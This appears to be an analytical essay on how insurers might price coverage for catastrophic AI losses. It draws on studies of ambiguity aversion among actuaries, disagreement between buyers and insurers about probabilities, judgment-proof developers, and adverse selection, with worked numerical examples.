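All of this depends on the other policies being unaffected by an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents currently comes from cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention the risk and aren't priced for it. If the nine other policies would pay out in the same event, the insurer would have to hold another $2 billion for the tenth, and the premium would return to $220 million. An insurer that covered only frontier AI would also have little to pool, because it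 would have only a few developers as customers. Trout expects such an insurer's premiums to be high but thinks the major developers could afford them. The developers might still choose not to buy the insurance.

Trout and colleagues offer their own pricing formula, which they call schematic. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure by several adjustment factors, including one for losses that could strike many policies together. It has no separate factor for an uncertain probability. This seems adequate for frequent, moderate losses, but it could mislead an underwriter who applied the formula to a catastrophe. Because the formula only multiplies, halving the probability halves the premium unless another factor also changes. But in the $2 billion example, halving the probability from 6 to 3 percent lowers the premium by less than a fifth, because the insurer needs the same capital in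 both cases.

### When the models disagree

The ruin constraint needs a probability of ruin, and an insurer with several catastrophe models has several of them. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, proposed that the insurer hold enough capital to satisfy the constraint under every model, which in practice means under the worst one. In 2019 the same two economists, as Dietz and Walker, published a more flexible version. The insurer holds the smallest sum *x* for which

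α × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed *x*) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate) ≤ ruin limit

The number α, between 0 and 1, represents the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At α = 1, only the most pessimistic model counts, as in the earlier proposal. Dietz and Walker call an insurer ambiguity-neutral if α is one half and ambiguity-averse if it is higher. The expected loss in the premium is still an average across all the models, so α affects only the capital.

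Dietz and Niehörster applied this rule to the hurricane models for Florida and Dominica, assuming a 10 percent cost of capital and a 1-in-200 ruin limit.

| | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Homes covered | About 5 million | 3,000 |
| Number of models | 15 | 6 |
| Premiums under single models | $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion | $0.47 million to $1.4 million |
| Average expected loss | $3.8 billion | $0.18 million |
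| Premium if ambiguity-neutral (α = 0.5) | $11.3 billion | $0.93 million |
| Premium if most averse (α = 1) | $13.6 billion | $1.33 million |
| Largest ambiguity load | 20% | 43% |

The ambiguity load, the part of the premium charged because the probability is ambiguous, is larger for Dominica than for Florida because the models disagree more about Dominica's 1-in-200 loss. In both places the load is smaller than the ordinary capital charge. For Florida, the insurer that is neutral to ambiguity charges $7.5 billion for capital, and the insurer most averse to it adds a little over $2 billion. A stricter ruin limit of 1 in 500 raises every Florida premium but reduces the largest load to 16 percent, because the models happen to disagree slightly less about that rarer loss.

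Dietz and Niehörster warn against taking these figures too literally, because they treated each set of homes as the insurer's entire business. Nobody knows what α real insurers have, so Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer look at the loads that different values produce and decide which seems reasonable. The rule therefore helps organize the underwriter's judgment but still depends on it.

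The rule works differently for the $2 billion AI policy because the loss is all or nothing. If two experts put the probability at 0.1 and 1 percent, the weighted probability exceeds the 0.5 percent limit when α is above 0.44. A neutral insurer therefore holds the full $2 billion in capital and charges $211 million, of which $11 million is the average of the two experts' expected losses. A more averse insurer charges the same, because that capital already covers the whole loss.

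A worse problem for AI is that the capital depends only on the two most extreme models. In Florida, leaving out any one of the others barely changed the premium. Hurricane modellers share data and methods, which limits how extreme a credible model can be. AI forecasters have no comparable constraint, so the underwriter's choice of which estimates to treat as credible may determine the price.

### Blending the models

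Insurers often combine conflicting models into one before they apply the ruin constraint. Frequency blending averages the models' probabilities for each size of loss, while severity blending averages their losses at each probability. The two methods usually produce different results.

When Dietz and Niehörster gave the 15 Florida models equal weight, frequency blending produced a premium of about $9.5 billion and severity blending about $10.5 billion. Both are below the $11.3 billion that their neutral insurer would charge, so an insurer that blends models can set prices as if it liked ambiguity. This is mainly because the neutral insurer gives the most pessimistic model half the weight when it sets its capital, whereas equal blending gives it one fifteenth. That model was an outlier in Florida, and after Dietz and Niehörster removed it, severity blending gave a premium just above the neutral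 one, though frequency blending still gave one below it. For Dominica, the blended premium would reach the neutral one only if the insurer gave the most pessimistic model more than 28 percent of the weight under severity blending, or 69 percent under frequency blending.

The gap could be large for AI. Suppose nine experts put the yearly probability of the $2 billion loss at 0.1 percent and a tenth expert puts it at 1 percent. The average estimate is 0.19 percent, so the expected loss is $3.8 million a year.

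- Under frequency blending, 0.19 percent is below the ruin limit. The insurer holds no capital and charges $3.8 million.
- Under severity blending, the 1-in-200 loss is zero according to nine experts and $2 billion according to the tenth. The insurer holds the average, $200 million, and charges $23.8 million.
- Under Dietz and Walker's rule with α = 0.5, the insurer holds $2 billion and charges $203.8 million.

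Severity blending gives the oddest result, because $200 million is more than the insurer needs in a normal year but only a tenth of what it needs in a catastrophe.

It is less clear that frequency blending shows a liking for ambiguity. An insurer that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should put the probability at 0.19 percent, and when it blends, it acts on that belief. In 2012, Walker and Dietz themselves described insurers that combine several models into a single probability as ambiguity-neutral. By that standard, blending ignores ambiguity, and the α = 0.5 insurer departs from neutrality by giving a lone pessimist half the weight. An insurer might have good reasons to do this, for example if it suspects that the nine optimists all relied on the same evidence. But it could then state the reason and openly give the pessimist more weight.

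### Experiments on insurance professionals

None of these rules shows what insurers actually do. To find out, researchers have mostly asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical policies that differ only in how well experts know the probability.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, had actuaries and other economically trained people set prices both as buyers and as insurers. For unlikely losses, people in both roles set higher prices when the probability was ambiguous, and insurers raised theirs more than buyers did. The effect weakened as losses became more likely. Buyers facing probable losses even preferred ambiguity, perhaps because it gave them some hope.

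The 1992 study by Hogarth and Kunreuther surveyed North American actuaries by mail and received over 460 usable answers. Each actuary had to price a warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. Some were told that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others were given the same figure as their best estimate, but were told that experts disagreed and to have no confidence in it. The parts would either fail independently or all fail together. The table gives the median prices for 100,000 computers and a 1 percent chance of breakdown, which makes the expected loss $1 per computer.

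| | Probability known | Probability ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All parts fail together | $1.22 | About $11 |

Each median comes from only about 14 to 22 actuaries. The shared uncertainty about *p* makes total losses more variable, which could explain part of the rise in the first row. It cannot explain the rise in the second row, where either all the parts fail or none do. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, predicts that ambiguity should not affect the price in that case, but that is where it had the largest effect. Six more actuaries refused to insure at any price. All six were given ambiguous probabilities, and five of them also had parts that would fail together, which is the combination an AI insurer would face.

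Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the form. Most began with the expected loss and adjusted it by rule of thumb. One multiplied by 1.25 when the probability was ambiguous and by 1 when it wasn't. Another added about 43 percent for an ambiguous 1 percent chance but only 25 percent for an ambiguous 65 percent chance. Nobody explicitly calculated a probability of ruin, but several complained that the questions omitted how much the company could afford to lose, which suggests that they would have used this information.

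Surveys reported in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) found that ambiguity also raised the prices set by reinsurers and by underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and on what terms. For a 1 percent chance that a leaking storage tank would cause a $1 million loss, underwriters' answers implied an average premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when they disagreed widely. If the size of the loss was uncertain as well, the premium was $32,300. For an earthquake, disagreement about the probability added only about 19 percent to underwriters' premiums. Among reinsurers, disagreement added between 26 and 69 percent, depending on the risk. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) describes the underwriter survey in more detail.

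These additions might accumulate, because an actuary recommends a price to an underwriter, who may also have to buy reinsurance. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each add 25 percent without knowing the others have too, the premium nearly doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers ask actuaries and underwriters to disclose their adjustments. That seems sensible for AI cover, where all three are likely to be unsure about the same probability.

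### Imprecise and conflicting estimates

In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) studied how 78 French actuaries priced risks with imprecise or conflicting probability estimates, which the early surveys had not separated. The actuaries charged more for both kinds of ambiguity than for a known probability, and the most when the experts contradicted one another.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, repeated the comparison with 80 people from US insurers. The participants imagined covering 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. In one version, two modelling firms both put the yearly probability at 1 percent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In a third, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent. Average one-year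 premiums were 25 percent higher with the range than with the agreed 1 percent, and 30 percent higher when the firms disagreed.

Much of this apparent ambiguity aversion may be arithmetic. The researchers chose 1 percent because it is the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 (the square root of their product). A participant who gave the two estimates equal weight would instead use the ordinary average, 1.25 percent, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250. That participant would charge 25 percent more even without disliking ambiguity.

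Cabantous and colleagues recognized this possibility and also compared the premiums with the ordinary average. But the paper gives the average expected loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250, so its risk premiums for the two ambiguous versions are $125 too high. With the correct figure, the average premium (a geometric mean, which a few very high answers affect less) was 28 percent above the expected loss both when the firms agreed and when they gave a range, and 33 percent above it when they conflicted. The ambiguity load almost disappears in these averages, but it remains in the medians. The median participant charged exactly the expected loss when the firms agreed, 20 percent above it for the range, and 54 percent above it for the conflict. The study therefore supports ambiguity aversion less strongly than its headline figures suggest.

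The study also did not confirm that insurers charge more when estimates conflict than when they are imprecise. Across the three hazards, participants charged 4.5 percent more for conflicting estimates, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They charged more for conflict over floods and hurricanes, though not significantly, and significantly less for conflict over fire. Whether insurers expect disagreement may matter. When the firms disagreed about fire, 44 percent of participants thought that at least one had done poor work, compared with 15 percent when they agreed. For hurricanes, about half found it unusual for the firms to agree on a precise figure. Insurers probably expect AI experts to disagree too, so they may not see disagreement as a sign of poor work.

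The choice of average matters much more for a catastrophe than for 1,000 homes. If two experts put the probability of the $2 billion loss at 0.1 and 1 percent, the ordinary average is 0.55 percent, which is above the ruin limit and gives a premium of $211 million. The geometric mean is 0.32 percent, which is below the limit and gives a premium of about $6 million. Forecasters often use the geometric mean because a single very high estimate affects it less. But an insurer that gives both experts equal weight should use the ordinary average, because it gives the expected loss.

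### What hypothetical prices show about real ones

The participants in these experiments lost nothing by choosing a bad price, and no competitor could undercut them. Many of the people invited didn't answer, and only 9 percent of the reinsurers did. Some of those reinsurers must have quoted less than the expected loss for one of the risks, which no reinsurer could do for long. In the study of 80 US insurers, about two thirds were actuaries and only three were underwriters, so few would have had the final say on a real policy. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to the 1993 surveys, stresses the influence of the organization and its setting, which a questionnaire mostly leaves out.

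The experiments also leave out the cost of capital, which seems to matter most in theory. Under Dietz and Walker's rule, ambiguity enters the price through capital. Participants in the 2011 study were supposed to exclude this cost from their premiums, though some may have included it anyway. If they did exclude it, a real insurer might add a capital charge to an already inflated premium.

Competition could push real prices either way. An insurer that charges nothing for ambiguity can undercut one that does. But Hogarth and Kunreuther describe Jeryl Mumpower's argument that the load protects insurers from the winner's curse. The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to win the business, and its estimate is likely to be too low. This problem gets worse as the estimates spread out, so an insurer should charge more for an ambiguous risk even if it cares only about expected profit.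 Such a load would survive competition because insurers that left it out would lose money.

Market data could settle this, but little exists because, as Hogarth and Kunreuther explain, a researcher would need records of policies that are identical except that the probability is ambiguous for some of them. Real risks with ambiguous probabilities also tend to differ from other risks in the size of the loss, the law and how much the buyer knows. *The Role of Actuaries and Underwriters in Insuring Ambiguous Risks* (1989) attributes insurers' refusal to cover pollution liability to ambiguity and supports this with laboratory experiments on actuaries. The experiments make this explanation plausible, but they can't rule out the others.

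Insurance professionals probably tend to ask for higher premiums when the probability of a rare loss is ambiguous. How much more they would charge for AI insurance is much harder to predict. The 2011 study used estimates that differed by a factor of four, and nobody has shown that the loads measured there would apply when experts differ by a factor of 100.

Interviews with reinsurers may be a better guide to when an insurer would sell AI cover at all. Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed some because so few had answered the survey. The preliminary results suggested that reinsurers would usually cover a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, but charge more for it. They tended to refuse at any price if they thought they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good their information was. An insurer that would accept a tenfold disagreement among forecasters may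 therefore still refuse to cover a frontier developer that withholds its test results.

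## When buyer and seller disagree about the probability

An insurer that has set a price still needs a customer willing to pay it, and the customer has its own estimate of the probability. Economists say that the two have heterogeneous beliefs if their estimates differ, whether because one side knows more or because they interpret the same evidence differently. Ghossoub (2012) points out in *Belief Heterogeneity in the Arrow-Borch-Raviv Insurance Model* that the classic theory of insurance assumes both sides agree on how likely every size of loss is. However, the insurer may have seen many similar losses and the buyer none.

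### The condition for a sale

A buyer wants to insure against a single possible loss of size *L*. The buyer and the insurer have the same information, but the buyer puts the probability of the loss at *b* and the insurer at *s*. An insurer with no expenses or capital costs will accept any premium above its expected loss, *s* × *L*. The most the buyer will pay depends on *b* and on how much the buyer dislikes risk. They can trade only if that amount is more than *s* × *L*.

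A standard way to model a risk-averse buyer is logarithmic utility, under which every halving of wealth hurts equally. The buyer's maximum is the premium that makes it as well off with cover as without. For a buyer with wealth *W*, this is

maximum premium = *W* × [1 − (1 − *L*/*W*)^*b*]

The table applies this to a buyer with wealth of 100 who could lose 50. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average outcome, pays at most *b* × *L*.

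| Buyer's probability | Insurer's probability | Least the insurer accepts | Most a risk-averse buyer pays | Most a risk-neutral buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the buyer is more pessimistic than the insurer, which makes a sale easier. Any price between 0.05 and 0.69 would look favorable to both. Even a risk-neutral buyer would want the policy, and the wide margin can cover the insurer's expenses and capital costs.

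If the buyer and seller agree that the probability is 1 percent, the only reason to trade is the buyer's dislike of risk. Avoiding the risk is worth 0.19 to the buyer here, so the insurer's other costs can't exceed that amount.

In the last two rows, the buyer is more optimistic than the insurer, so they will only agree on a price if risk aversion outweighs the disagreement. It does when the insurer's estimate is 1.3 percent, but not in the last row, where the estimates differ tenfold and the buyer offers 0.07 for cover that the insurer won't sell below 0.50. If developers are as overconfident as Trout suspects, that row is the relevant one for AI.

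### How much disagreement risk aversion can bridge

The buyer in the example will pay up to 0.69 to insure a loss of 50, so a sale is possible only if the insurer puts the probability at 1.38 percent or less, about 1.4 times the buyer's estimate. Risk aversion matters more when the loss would take nearly all of the buyer's wealth. The same buyer will pay up to 2.28 to insure a loss of 90, so the insurer's probability can be about 2.5 times the buyer's. These ratios hardly change if the buyer's probability is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

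The buyer and insurer can disagree more about the probability and still agree on a policy if it covers only part of the loss, because the first units of cover are worth the most to the buyer. If the insurer puts the probability of the 90 loss at 3 percent, the buyer will refuse full cover but would want a policy that pays about 23. Some partial cover is worth buying until the insurer's probability reaches about nine times the buyer's for the loss of 90, or about twice the buyer's for the loss of 50.

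Some of the disagreements about AI fit within these limits. The general public's forecasts of a major AI-driven event work out at 1.7 percent a year and the experts' at 3.9 percent, which is 2.3 times as high. If a business believed the first figure and its insurer the second, they could agree on full cover for a loss of 90 but on no cover for a loss of 50. If their estimates differed tenfold, they could not agree on even partial cover for either loss. A more risk-averse buyer could still reach a deal when the disagreement was larger than these limits allow. The developers and insurers who negotiate cover may also disagree less than the forecasters do, but neither side publishes its estimates.

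Capital costs use up the same margin. Suppose the insurer has to set aside the full 90 and capital costs 10 percent a year. The capital charge is then 9, about four times the most the buyer will pay, so they cannot trade even if they agree that the probability is 1 percent. The insurer needs either a pool of other risks backed by the same capital or a buyer whose estimate of the probability is much higher than its own. If the insurer's estimate is 1 percent, the buyer's would have to be at least 4.5 percent.

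All this assumes that the buyer is risk-averse, as an individual might be. Economists often model large firms as risk-neutral, and Trout treats this as typical, since a large company's risks are already spread over many operations. A risk-neutral developer that is even slightly more optimistic than its insurer will not buy cover for protection alone. According to Trout, large firms that buy insurance do so mainly for the services that come with it, such as loss prevention and claims handling. If the developer puts the annual chance of a $2 billion catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the insurer puts it at 1 percent, their estimates of the expected loss differ by $18 million a year. The services would have to be worth at least that much to the developer, even if the insurer's capital cost nothing.

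### How disagreement changes the contract

So far the buyer and seller have disagreed about the probability of one loss of a fixed size. Most policies cover losses of many sizes, and the two may agree on the probability of some losses but not others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked out the best contract when buyer and insurer agree about the probability of every loss. If the buyer is risk-averse, the insurer is risk-neutral, and the premium is proportional to the insurer's expected payments, the buyer should bear every loss up to a fixed deductible and insure everything above it. A dollar of cover costs the same for a large loss as for an equally likely small one, but the buyer needs the money most after a large loss. The buyer therefore insures the largest losses first and works downwards until more cover is no longer worth its price.

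When beliefs differ, cover can look cheap or expensive to the buyer depending on the size of the loss. Ghossoub derives a formula for the best contract in terms of the ratio of the two probabilities. With logarithmic utility, it reduces to a simple rule for losses that the contract covers in part:

buyer's wealth after the loss = *k* × (buyer's probability ÷ insurer's probability)

The constant *k* is the same for every size of loss, so if the two sides agree, the buyer ends up with the same wealth after any insured loss, as under Arrow's deductible. If the insurer thinks one loss is twice as likely as the buyer does, the buyer chooses cover that leaves them with half that wealth after it.

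Suppose a company with wealth of 100 could suffer a loss of 20 or 80. The company and its insurer both put the chance of the smaller loss at 5 percent. The insurer puts the chance of the larger loss at 1 percent and charges 10 percent more than the payments it expects to make. The table shows which contract the company would choose, depending on how likely it thinks the larger loss is.

| Company's probability for the loss of 80 | Insurer pays after a loss of 20 | Insurer pays after a loss of 80 | Premium |
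|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.6 | 80 | 1.46 |
| 1% (agreed) | 10.5 | 70.5 | 1.35 |
| 0.5% | 9.9 | 25.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.2% | 9.7 | 0 | 0.53 |

When the company and the insurer agree on the probabilities, the company bears about 9.5 of either loss. If the company's probability for the larger loss is half the insurer's, it buys almost two thirds less cover for that loss and barely changes its cover for the smaller one. Once the insurer's probability for the larger loss is about 4.6 times the company's, the company stops insuring against it.

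The third row looks like an ordinary policy with a limit of about 25. Insurers impose low limits to protect themselves, but here the buyer would choose one itself because it thinks cover for the larger loss costs too much. So when an AI company has modest cover for everyday failures and almost none for catastrophes, its insurer may have refused to sell more catastrophe cover, or the company may not have wanted more at that price.

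In the first row, the company is more pessimistic than its insurer about the larger loss, so it wants full cover for that loss but only partial cover for the smaller one. This creates a different problem, because the company would be better off if a loss of 20 grew into a loss of 80. Chi (2018), in *On the Optimality of a Straight Deductible under Belief Heterogeneity*, excludes such contracts by requiring that neither party pay less when the loss is larger. The company in this example would prefer to pay less for the larger loss, so the best it can do under this rule is to pay the same amount for both, which is a flat deductible like Arrow's.

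Ghossoub's main theorem covers pessimistic buyers like this one. It requires a condition Ghossoub calls vigilance, which means roughly that the insurer does not think large losses are likelier, relative to small ones, than the buyer does. An optimistic developer facing a worried insurer would violate it. The theorem also includes an earlier model by Marshall, in which the two sides disagree about whether a loss will happen but agree on how large it would be. The policy then still has a flat deductible, and the buyer treats the disagreement as an extra charge on every unit of cover. A dispute about how often AI systems fail should therefore mostly make cover more expensive, while a dispute about the worst failures should remove cover for the largest losses.

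The effect is more extreme if neither side is risk-averse. Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility*, find that the best contract then divides the loss into layers, such as the first $100 million and the next $400 million. A risk-neutral buyer wants to insure a layer only if it thinks losses will reach that layer more often than the price implies. A developer that agrees with its insurer about small losses but is more optimistic about large ones would buy no insurance.

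The buyers in that study consider a range of probabilities and judge each contract by the worst one. In the paper's numerical examples, a wider range made them willing to pay more. A similarly cautious developer that could not choose between 0.1 and 1 percent would act as if it believed 1 percent. An uncertain buyer could therefore purchase insurance that a buyer confident in a low estimate would decline.

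Birghila and colleagues also show that if the insurer thinks an event is impossible and the buyer does not, the best contract for the buyer covers that event in full, at no charge. Something similar happened with NotPetya, except that the insurers had not thought of the event, and the buyers probably had not planned to get free cover for it.

Differing beliefs can lead two parties to exchange payments even when they have no combined risk to insure. Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints*, study two parties whose combined wealth is certain, so payments only move risk from one to the other. If the parties share beliefs and dislike risk, the best arrangement leaves neither with any risk. If their beliefs differ, each pays in the outcomes it thinks relatively unlikely and receives money in the others, up to a cap on what each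 can pay. Boonen and Ghossoub describe such trades as betting rather than hedging. For AI catastrophes, the cap could matter as much as the beliefs, because without it an insurer that thinks a catastrophe nearly impossible would promise more than it owns.

### Reasons to decline cover at an agreed probability

A developer may refuse a fairly priced policy even if it accepts the insurer's probability. Suppose both put the chance of a $20 billion liability at 1 percent a year, and the developer owns $5 billion. Insuring the full liability would cost the insurer an expected $200 million a year. A risk-neutral developer would pay at most $50 million a year for that policy, because without insurance it could lose only its $5 billion before bankruptcy ended its obligations. The victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

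Buying a much smaller policy wouldn't help the developer. With $5 billion of cover, the insurer would pay the victims $5 billion, but the developer would still owe them $15 billion and lose everything. The first $15 billion of cover benefits only the victims, and the developer's assets are fully protected only if it buys the full $20 billion. A developer that could owe far more than it owns therefore has little reason to buy a moderate amount of catastrophe cover. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take less care.

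Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the catastrophe and on their finances, which have changed quickly. Trout considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could feasibly cover for one company. From 2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, that smaller startups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. That would cover a $20 billion liability several times over, but not the damage from a pandemic. Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so after a catastrophe its suppliers might compete with the victims for the cash.

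Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs owners the company's future profits as well as the money it already has, which gives them more reason to avoid it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at over $1 trillion, so this should matter a lot for Anthropic. But liability insurance would preserve those profits only if the company could carry on after the disaster. If customers left or the government closed it down, the owners would lose most of the value with or without insurance. In the same model, a company that is more likely to fail from low profits than from an accident spends less on precautions, and a developer afraid of falling behind its rivals might well spend less on insurance for the same reason.

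The managers who decide whether to buy insurance may also have shorter time horizons than the owners. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, a chief executive who stays for four years without buying insurance saves the premium every year and has a 96 percent chance of leaving before a catastrophe happens.

Some developers may expect the government to rescue them. If the developer in the example thinks there is an even chance of a rescue, its expected loss without insurance falls from $50 million to $25 million a year, an eighth of what the insurer needs. An outsider would struggle to tell this developer from one that thought the catastrophe much less likely.

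In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" because of AI's economic importance, though he did not want it to write OpenAI's policies. Weeks later, the company's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for data centre financing, then withdrew the remark. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees. Albergotti argued in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (2025) that no technology company is too big to fail.

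That dispute was about bad investments, and a government could refuse to rescue a company from those but still pay after a catastrophe. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry collapse. A bailout protects a developer's owners, but relief for victims protects the owners only if the government doesn't recover the money from the company afterwards. Altman's remark is decent evidence that OpenAI expects government involvement, but it doesn't show that the company has bought less insurance as a result.

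Unclear legal liability can also stop a sale if the two sides disagree about how a court would rule. If both think a court would hold the developer liable in two cases out of five, each multiplies its expected loss by 0.4, and the ratio between their estimates stays the same. But if the developer expects to be held liable in one case out of five and the insurer expects three out of five, their estimates differ by a factor of three even when they agree about the probability and size of the catastrophe. Such disagreements seem likely. Trout notes that, without significant changes to the law, developers would probably escape liability for various harms caused by many AI agents interacting, because nobody could easily show whose agent was the cause.

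### When others want the developer insured

A developer that sees no value in a policy may still buy it to satisfy someone else. Trout says that general liability and cyber policies are practically required for selling to large businesses. The value of those sales then raises the maximum premium the developer will pay.

This works well for small policies. If the developer puts the chance of a claim on a $50 million policy at 0.1 percent and the insurer puts it at 1 percent, the developer will think the policy is overpriced by $450,000 a year, but one large customer could easily be worth more than that. For the $2 billion catastrophe policy described earlier, the insurer might charge $220 million for something the developer values at $2 million. Few customers would insist on that policy, since they mostly want to know that the developer can pay for harm to them, and most victims of a catastrophe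 would be people who aren't its customers. The policies that customers ask for also tend to exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Investors could demand more coverage, but there is little evidence that they do. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, warned investors that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". The company's expected valuation of more than $1 trillion suggests that the warning deterred few of them. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence about actual negotiations with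 insurers. Still, whether a buyer finds the terms reasonable depends on its own estimate of the risk as well as the insurer's price.

Insurers have sometimes been the reluctant side. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, summarizing a Financial Times report from October 2025, says that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover for AI risks. OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover and was considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims. This would make sense for a company that thought insurers were overestimating its risks, but also for one that agreed with them and could not find a seller. In a catastrophe, the fund would not cover victims' losses beyond the amount set aside.

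Regulators can require developers to buy insurance regardless of how likely they think a catastrophe is, as many governments do with drivers. The developer's estimate then no longer affects whether it buys insurance, but an insurer must still be willing to sell it.

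## Telling disagreement from private information, and insurance from betting

When a developer and an insurer put different probabilities on a catastrophe, the insurer should care whether the developer knows more or merely reads the same evidence differently. If the developer has private information, its wish to buy cover suggests that the risk is higher than the insurer estimated, and the insurer should raise the price or withdraw. This problem is called adverse selection. If the two merely disagree, the developer's wish to buy shows only what it believes, and the insurer has no reason to change its own estimate.

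Ghossoub points out that the standard models of adverse selection contain no disagreement. Buyer and insurer agree on how likely a loss is for a low-risk customer and for a high-risk one, but only the buyer knows which kind it is.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a developer wants a $100 million policy against losses caused by its new coding agent. The developer puts the yearly chance of a full loss at 0.2 percent, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. It offers a yearly premium of $280,000, but the insurer refuses.

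Disagreement could explain this. Both sides have studied the same tests, but the insurer thinks they point to a 1 percent chance, so it won't accept less than $1 million.

Private information could also explain it. The insurer accepts that 0.2 percent is right for a developer with clean internal tests. But it suspects that one developer in ten has seen a bad result that puts the chance at 5 percent, and it can't tell which ones have. The average chance is then 0.68 percent, so the insurer must charge at least $680,000. Developers with clean tests won't pay that much. That would leave only developers with bad results, and each of them has an expected cost of $5 million to cover.

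The simplest way to tell disagreement from private information is for the developer to open its test records. If the records are clean and the insurer was worried about hidden results, it should now accept the $280,000. If it still wants $1 million, the two sides disagree. Another clue is whether the insurer charges more per dollar of cover when a developer asks for more. An insurer worried about hidden results should do so even if it has plenty of capital, because the request itself is suspicious.

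With many policies, an insurer could also check whether the companies that buy the most cover make more claims than similar companies that buy less. Private information would produce this pattern, but so would moral hazard, and there are too few frontier developers to run the test. A developer's willingness to accept a large deductible shows that it expects few losses, but it may expect this because it is overconfident rather than safe.

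### When the insurer knows more

The insurer is sometimes the better-informed side. An insurer that covers 500 businesses using the same AI model sees claims from all of them, while a dentist whose chatbot runs on that model sees only what happens with their own. To the dentist, a high quote could mean that the model is dangerous or that the insurer is taking advantage of a customer who can't check.

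*The Value of Ignoring Risk* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2020) models competing insurers that each have a private but imperfect signal of the risk. An insurer that thinks the risk is low has an incentive to pretend it is high so that it can charge more. It will be honest only if honesty is also profitable, so insurers keep making profits despite competition. When customers can infer the insurers' information from prices, they typically end up with much less than full cover, even if the signals are very precise. Customers could get full cover in an earlier model by Bertrand Villeneuve, in which insurers know each customer's risk exactly. The lack of full cover therefore seems to depend on insurers being uncertain themselves, as they would be about AI.

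### The agreement and no-trade theorems

In his 1976 agreement theorem, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal probability estimates if they start with the same probabilities (a common prior), update them correctly on whatever evidence each receives, and have common knowledge of the resulting estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

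Suppose a developer and an insurer both start with a 1 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. The developer gets a test result that is half as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, and lowers its estimate to 0.5 percent. The insurer sees incident reports that are twice as likely if the model is flawed, and raises its estimate to 2 percent. If they then tell each other their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Provided the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, both return to 1 percent without sharing the evidence itself.

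Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to trade in 1982. Their no-trade theorem assumes that risk-averse traders with a common prior have already divided their risks as well as they can, and that some of them then receive private news. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade, that trade can't leave anyone better off in expectation. The others' willingness to trade is evidence of what they have learned, and once each trader takes it into account, the apparent profit disappears.

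The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary insurance because an uninsured developer hasn't yet divided its risks well, so it can gain by moving risk to an insurer even if neither side has new information. But suppose the developer buys the best policy available in January and asks to double it in March, although nothing public has changed. The theorem does apply to that request, and the insurer should want to know whether the developer has learned something privately since January. Private information can also prevent ordinary insurance, as the coding-agent example shows.

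Both theorems depend on a common prior, which is doubtful for events without precedent. When losses are frequent, people who start with different probabilities soon see enough claims for their estimates to converge. AI catastrophes don't provide that evidence. Someone who initially found yearly chances of 0.1 and 1 percent equally plausible would need about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

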